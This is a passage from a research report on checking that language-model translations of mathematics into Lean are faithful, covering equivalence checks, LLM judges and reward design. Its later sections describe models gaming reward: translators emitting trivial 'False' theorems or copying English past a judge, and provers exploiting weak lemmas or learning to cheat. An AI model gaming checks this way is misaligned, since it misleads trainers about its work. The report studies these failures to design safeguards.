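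Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, test whole theorems this way. Their benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate and research level, each with a reference statement T that mathematicians have checked. A language model proposes simpler statements S₁ to S_n, called shadows, and Lean confirms that together they are equivalent to T. A new translation T′ passes if Lean accepts

T′ ⇒ S₁, T′ ⇒ S₂, …, T′ ⇒ S_n

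and

S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ S_n ⇒ T′

A translation that drops a conclusion is too weak and fails one of the first tests, while one that drops a hypothesis is usually too strong and fails the last test.

The best-performing system, Claude Opus 4.8 with extra search tools, produced a Lean theorem and proof that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed the tests. Experts reviewed compiled translations from six other set-ups, and their judgements matched the test results in 98.8% of cases. They judged every translation that passed to be faithful, but 7% of the faithful ones failed because of mismatched names.

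The tests are very accurate, but they need a trusted reference statement. Preparing the tests took about another ten minutes per problem. At that rate, 100,000 lemmas would take about 16,700 hours, not counting the references. Han and colleagues keep the tests hidden because a system that could see them might optimise for the tests instead of the theorem.

### Proving two versions equivalent

If a trusted reference exists, a more direct check is to have Lean prove that the new statement and the reference imply each other. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) developed a widely used version of this check, BEq+, from an earlier measure called BEq. BEq+ assumes one statement and tries a fixed series of tactics to prove the other, then does the same in reverse. It needs no language model and runs on an ordinary processor.

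They also had to correct the references, because 118 of the 371 entries in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet had mistakes. The corrected set is called ProofNet#. To measure how well such checks work, they released ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 translations that people had labelled correct or incorrect. BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the correct ones, so a failed check is weak evidence that a translation is wrong.

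An unrestricted prover would find more equivalences but would also accept unrelated statements as equivalent. Any two theorems imply each other, so a strong prover can prove each one without using the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given 104 pairs of statements with different meanings. Under two of the four prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the pairs respectively, and Lean accepted the proofs.

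Li and colleagues therefore restrict which proofs count. Their program reads the proof term and allows only certain steps, such as rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation from the library, changing variables, and adding or dropping parts of a statement. Every branch of the proof must also make real use of the assumed statement. With this audit, none of the 104 pairs passed, while 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%) passed under the best prompt.

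The zero is less impressive than it looks. Most of the 104 pairs were originally labelled "equivalent". Li and colleagues re-examined 88 of them because their own programs had not accepted both directions, and people then changed the labels. Pairs that the audit wrongly accepted were less likely to be re-examined. Li and colleagues also ran a more convincing test on 100 pairs with different meanings, half of them built for the purpose. BEq+ accepted 54 pairs, including all 18 in which one statement had an extra claim that was easy to prove. Their own search program, which uses no language model, accepted none.

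Even a perfect equivalence check passes a translation that repeats a mistake in the reference it is compared with. Equivalence may also be the wrong standard. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) argues that mutual implication alone is not enough, and instead uses the test of whether one English sentence could describe both statements.

For a new lemma there is no reference, but a trainer could have two models translate the same English independently and accept the lemma only if the versions are equivalent. This would catch a mistake that only one model made, but miss one that both made, such as misreading "natural number" in the same way. It would also reject good lemmas. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tried BEq on 183 pairs of translations that had been judged faithful, each pair from the same English statement.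 BEq proved only 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 unresolved.

### Back into English

A reader can also check a formal statement by translating the Lean back into English. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), one language model sees only the Lean statement and describes it in ordinary language. A second model then checks whether this description and the textbook statement imply each other. If the first model saw the textbook, it might copy the intended meaning instead of reading the code.

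The method works well for mistakes that are visible in a literal reading. The mistranslated lemma `has_min'` would become "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(x) ≤ f(y)", which clearly does not mean that f has a smallest value. But if a lemma resembles a familiar theorem, the translator may write down the familiar theorem instead. It may also turn `a / b` into "a divided by b", which is accurate but doesn't show that Lean sets the result to 0 when b is 0.

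Similarity scores compare texts numerically, without a reader. Yang and colleagues used SBERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They used it to flag 15.2% of the items from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F test results as misaligned. They note that this is close to the 16.4% error rate that experts found when they checked the benchmark's statements for *ReForm* (2025), a system for translating mathematics into Lean.

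The score and the experts flagged similar numbers of statements, but not necessarily the same ones. A program that flagged 15.2% of statements at random would match the experts' total equally well, but would catch only about 15% of the errors. The share that the score flags also depends on the chosen cutoff.

These scores mostly measure shared wording, and a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of a theorem. *FormalAlign* (2024) gives an example using two common scores, each with a maximum of 1. When a Lean statement contained a wrong constant, BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, was still 0.95, and BERTScore, which compares lists of numbers as SBERT does, was 1.00. When a condition was missing, the scores were 0.82 and 0.98. A 15.2% rate from such a score is therefore the share of statements that look unusual next to their English, not an error rate.

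### What a judge's error rates mean for 100,000 lemmas

A language model can compare the English and the Lean directly, with no reference statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 benchmark problems with known labels. For each problem they asked separately about six types of error, 552 questions in total. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors (its recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (its precision).

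Suppose a training run checks 100,000 lemma statements, of which 5% are wrong. With a recall of 0.91, the judge flags 4,550 of the 5,000 wrong statements and misses 450. If its precision stayed at 0.24, it would also flag about 14,400 correct statements.

But precision depends on how common errors are. Zhang and colleagues give the general formula. If a fraction e of the statements is wrong, the judge misses a fraction m of these and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the good ones, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

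e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

The audit's figures, which include an accuracy of 54.6%, imply that about 15% of the 552 questions concerned a real error and that GPT-5.2 raised a false alarm on about 52% of the others. At that false-alarm rate (f = 0.52), the 95,000 correct lemmas would produce about 49,000 false alarms instead of 14,400, and only 8% of the flagged lemmas would be wrong. These rates are for a single question, so asking all six about each lemma would produce even more false alarms.

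Other tests give very different rates. The next table applies four of them to the same 100,000 lemmas. The percentages come from published results, and the second row also uses the make-up of the test set that *Sage* (2026) reports.

| Judge and material | Wrong statements flagged | Correct statements flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one type of error at a time, benchmark problems | 91% | 52% | 49,000 | 8% |
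| Gemini 2.5 Pro, school and undergraduate problems (ReForm) | 65% | 3% | 2,900 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together, university textbooks (Zhang and colleagues) | 91% | 9% | 8,900 | 34% |
| Nine votes from three 2026 models, postgraduate and research problems (Han and colleagues) | 93% | 91% | 86,000 | 5% |

The judges can't be ranked from these rows because the rows use different statements, but the results show that a judge's accuracy on one kind of mathematics is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The panel in the last row, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had three votes each, rejected nearly everything. Only about 5% of its flags were right, roughly what flagging at random would achieve. On ProofNet, Han and colleagues' judges accepted 89% of the faithful translations. The research-level theorems are longer and usually need several definitions of their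 own, as new lemmas about an open problem would.

Stricter instructions may help when the statement is a lemma that represents one step of a proof. The rubric in *FaithSieve* (2026) treats some faults as critical, so a lemma that proves the converse of the step, or assumes what the step was meant to prove, fails regardless of its other scores.

### Judges from late 2026

Newer models do better, at least on easier material. In *Lean Finder V2* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 98 of 100 pairs, but the task was matching search queries to library theorems, whose Lean code is already known to be good. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) tested models on 98 statements from papers with Lean projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol correctly judged how the Lean code related to the paper about 92% of the time, but 17.9% of the system's reports that a result had been formalized were wrong.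 Most of the 98 statements had no complete formal version, so a model could be right about most of them without being reliable on the few that did.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more thorough procedure. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run Lean to check how a definition behaves, classified each rejected translation, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the classification. The researchers tested this procedure on 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had labelled. The two models flagged 47 of the 57 translations that most labellers considered unfaithful. They also flagged four of the 12 that most labellers considered faithful, but Lean confirmed a real error in two of those four.

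Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate 227 textbook statements, and used the older GPT-5.2 to judge the translations. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled. The two reviewers attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge, which often rejected correct statements written in unusual ways. Lean also proved the two versions equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

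A judge's rejections become less reliable as the translator improves. If a judge misses 10% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good statements, 79% of its rejections are correct when the translator is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are correct when it is wrong 1% of the time. The textbooks are public, though, so the models may have been trained on these statements, and their error rate on new mathematics could be much higher.

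### What experts miss

People who know both the mathematics and Lean are still the standard for judging the other methods, but they sometimes disagree. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers check a random sample of translations by Aristotle, and the rate of agreement between any two reviewers ranged from 76% to 91%.

The reviewers disagreed about the Lean translation of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks equivalent but is false, because mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. The textbook presumably meant invertible matrices. The reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, and the two language-model judges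 gave it 6 and 10.

Definitions need the most attention from reviewers. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a partly autonomous formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. The formalization compiled with no placeholders left, but an expert found serious problems in its definitions and in how generally it stated its theorems. When the agents revised it, they responded well to feedback that a program could check but remained weak at choosing definitions.

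In the discussion that Rute started about Lean proofs of open problems, Timothy Chow said that a "random" lemma from a preprint is considerably harder to check than a claimed proof of a well-known conjecture. Many people have already read mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example.

### When the judge becomes part of the reward

A judge that filters finished data makes a fixed number of mistakes. If its verdict is part of the reward, the model learns which statements the judge accepts and can earn reward by exploiting its mistakes. Li and colleagues also point out the opposite danger, that training against a judge that rejects valid rewordings limits the model. The model would learn to avoid unusual formulations, some of which new mathematics may need.

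A judge that rejects most wrong translations will probably still accept one if a model makes enough attempts. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, made deliberately wrong versions of ProofNet statements and found that one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, rejected 79.7% of them. If a model makes eight wrong translations and the judge's decisions are independent, it would reject all eight about 16% of the time (0.797⁸). Their better judge, DeepSeek-V3, rejected 93.5%. Under the same assumption, it would accept at least one of 32 wrong translations about 88% of the time, and GRPO would then train the model to produce more like it.

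Huang and colleagues trained a translator with a reward of 1 if its statement compiled and the judge found it consistent with the English, and 0 otherwise. When they removed the judge, the model soon wrote the same irrelevant statement for every problem. Their example is a theorem whose conclusion is `False`, with `sorry` as its proof. When they kept the judge but removed the compiler, the model copied the English problem into its answer instead of writing Lean, and the judge accepted this 75% of the time.

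With both checks in place, they found no evidence of reward hacking. They compared human verdicts on 100 translations with those of Qwen2.5-7B, which approved 50.4% while people approved 38.8%, a gap of 11.6 points. The gap was 12.4 points for a translator trained by another method, so this training had not widened it. But most of the training reward had come from DeepSeek-V3, and the comparison would not have revealed any tricks the model had learned that worked only on that judge.

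ReForm reports scores from its training judge, CriticLean-14B, from a separate judge and from people. On miniF2F, CriticLean accepted 92.2% of the trained 8-billion-parameter model's translations, the other judge 87.7%, and people 86.1%. On ProofNet the figures were 69.4%, 65.6% and 69.4%. CriticLean also gave higher scores than the other judge to a rival model that had not trained on its verdicts, by 5.8 points on miniF2F and 7.5 on ProofNet, so its higher scores for ReForm are not a sign of gaming.

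These results are reassuring, but both translators earned reward only for fidelity. They didn't have to prove their statements, so they gained nothing by making them weaker. A prover that writes its own lemmas earns credit only if the judge accepts the statement and Lean accepts a proof, so it gains whenever its formal statement is weaker than the English and the judge doesn't notice. Neither study tested a model with that incentive. The closest case is the conjecture-writing model in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, where a fixed judge of relevance kept the model from degenerating.

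### Fixing the target or auditing the lemmas

One way a trainer can avoid relying on a judge's verdict about each lemma is to have people write the target theorem and every definition it uses in the kind of trusted file that comparator requires. A lemma then earns credit only when Lean has accepted both its proof and a proof of the target theorem that uses the lemma.

Under this rule, as in a finished proof, the meaning of a lemma no longer matters. The model can invent its own definitions, because the trusted file fixes what the target means. People only have to check the targets, perhaps 1,000 of them instead of 100,000 lemmas.

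This rule makes the reward signal sparser. A useful lemma from a failed attempt, like the one about shortest paths that ProD-RL's model proved, gets no reward until some attempt connects it to the target. If the trainer gives rewards only when every lemma in the derivation has a proof, rewards are as rare as complete proofs. Rewarding each proved lemma as soon as a derivation exists would give an earlier signal, but it could again reward a plan that rests on a false lemma. The rule also doesn't address premises 3 and 4, since a model can still cite a trivial lemma for show or split one lemma into ten.

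The other design gives credit for lemmas immediately and has experts review a random sample. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a trick that affects 1% of the lemmas. If each review takes ten minutes, the sample takes 50 hours. It should come from the lemmas that received credit, because weak statements are overrepresented among them. The trainer also has to repeat the audit during the run. LongCat's prover learned to cheat within a few dozen training steps, so reviewers can't infer much about the second week from a sample taken on the first day.

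An audit of this kind measures the error rate but hardly reduces it. If 5% of 100,000 credited lemmas are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of the 5,000 wrong ones. The model has already learned from the other wrong ones, so an audit is useful only if the trainer is willing to stop, go back to an earlier version of the model and change the reward.

| Design | Trust it removes | Trust that remains | Main cost |
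|---|---|---|---|
| A judge scores every lemma | In the model's own translations | In the judge, against a model trained to please it | Good lemmas lost to false alarms |
| Experts audit a sample | In the judge's long-run accuracy | In the experts, and in the lemmas between audits | Expert time, and training lost when an audit fails |
| Lemmas must lead to a fixed target | In the meaning of every lemma | In the target and its definitions | Expert work on each target, and a sparser signal |

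For a prover that writes its lemmas directly in Lean, the fixed target is the better choice because it replaces a judgement about meaning with a proof that Lean can check. A trainer who wants to score the steps of an informal argument that has no formal derivation yet can't use a fixed target and has to use a judge. Reviewers who do not see the judge's verdicts should then audit the credited lemmas regularly.
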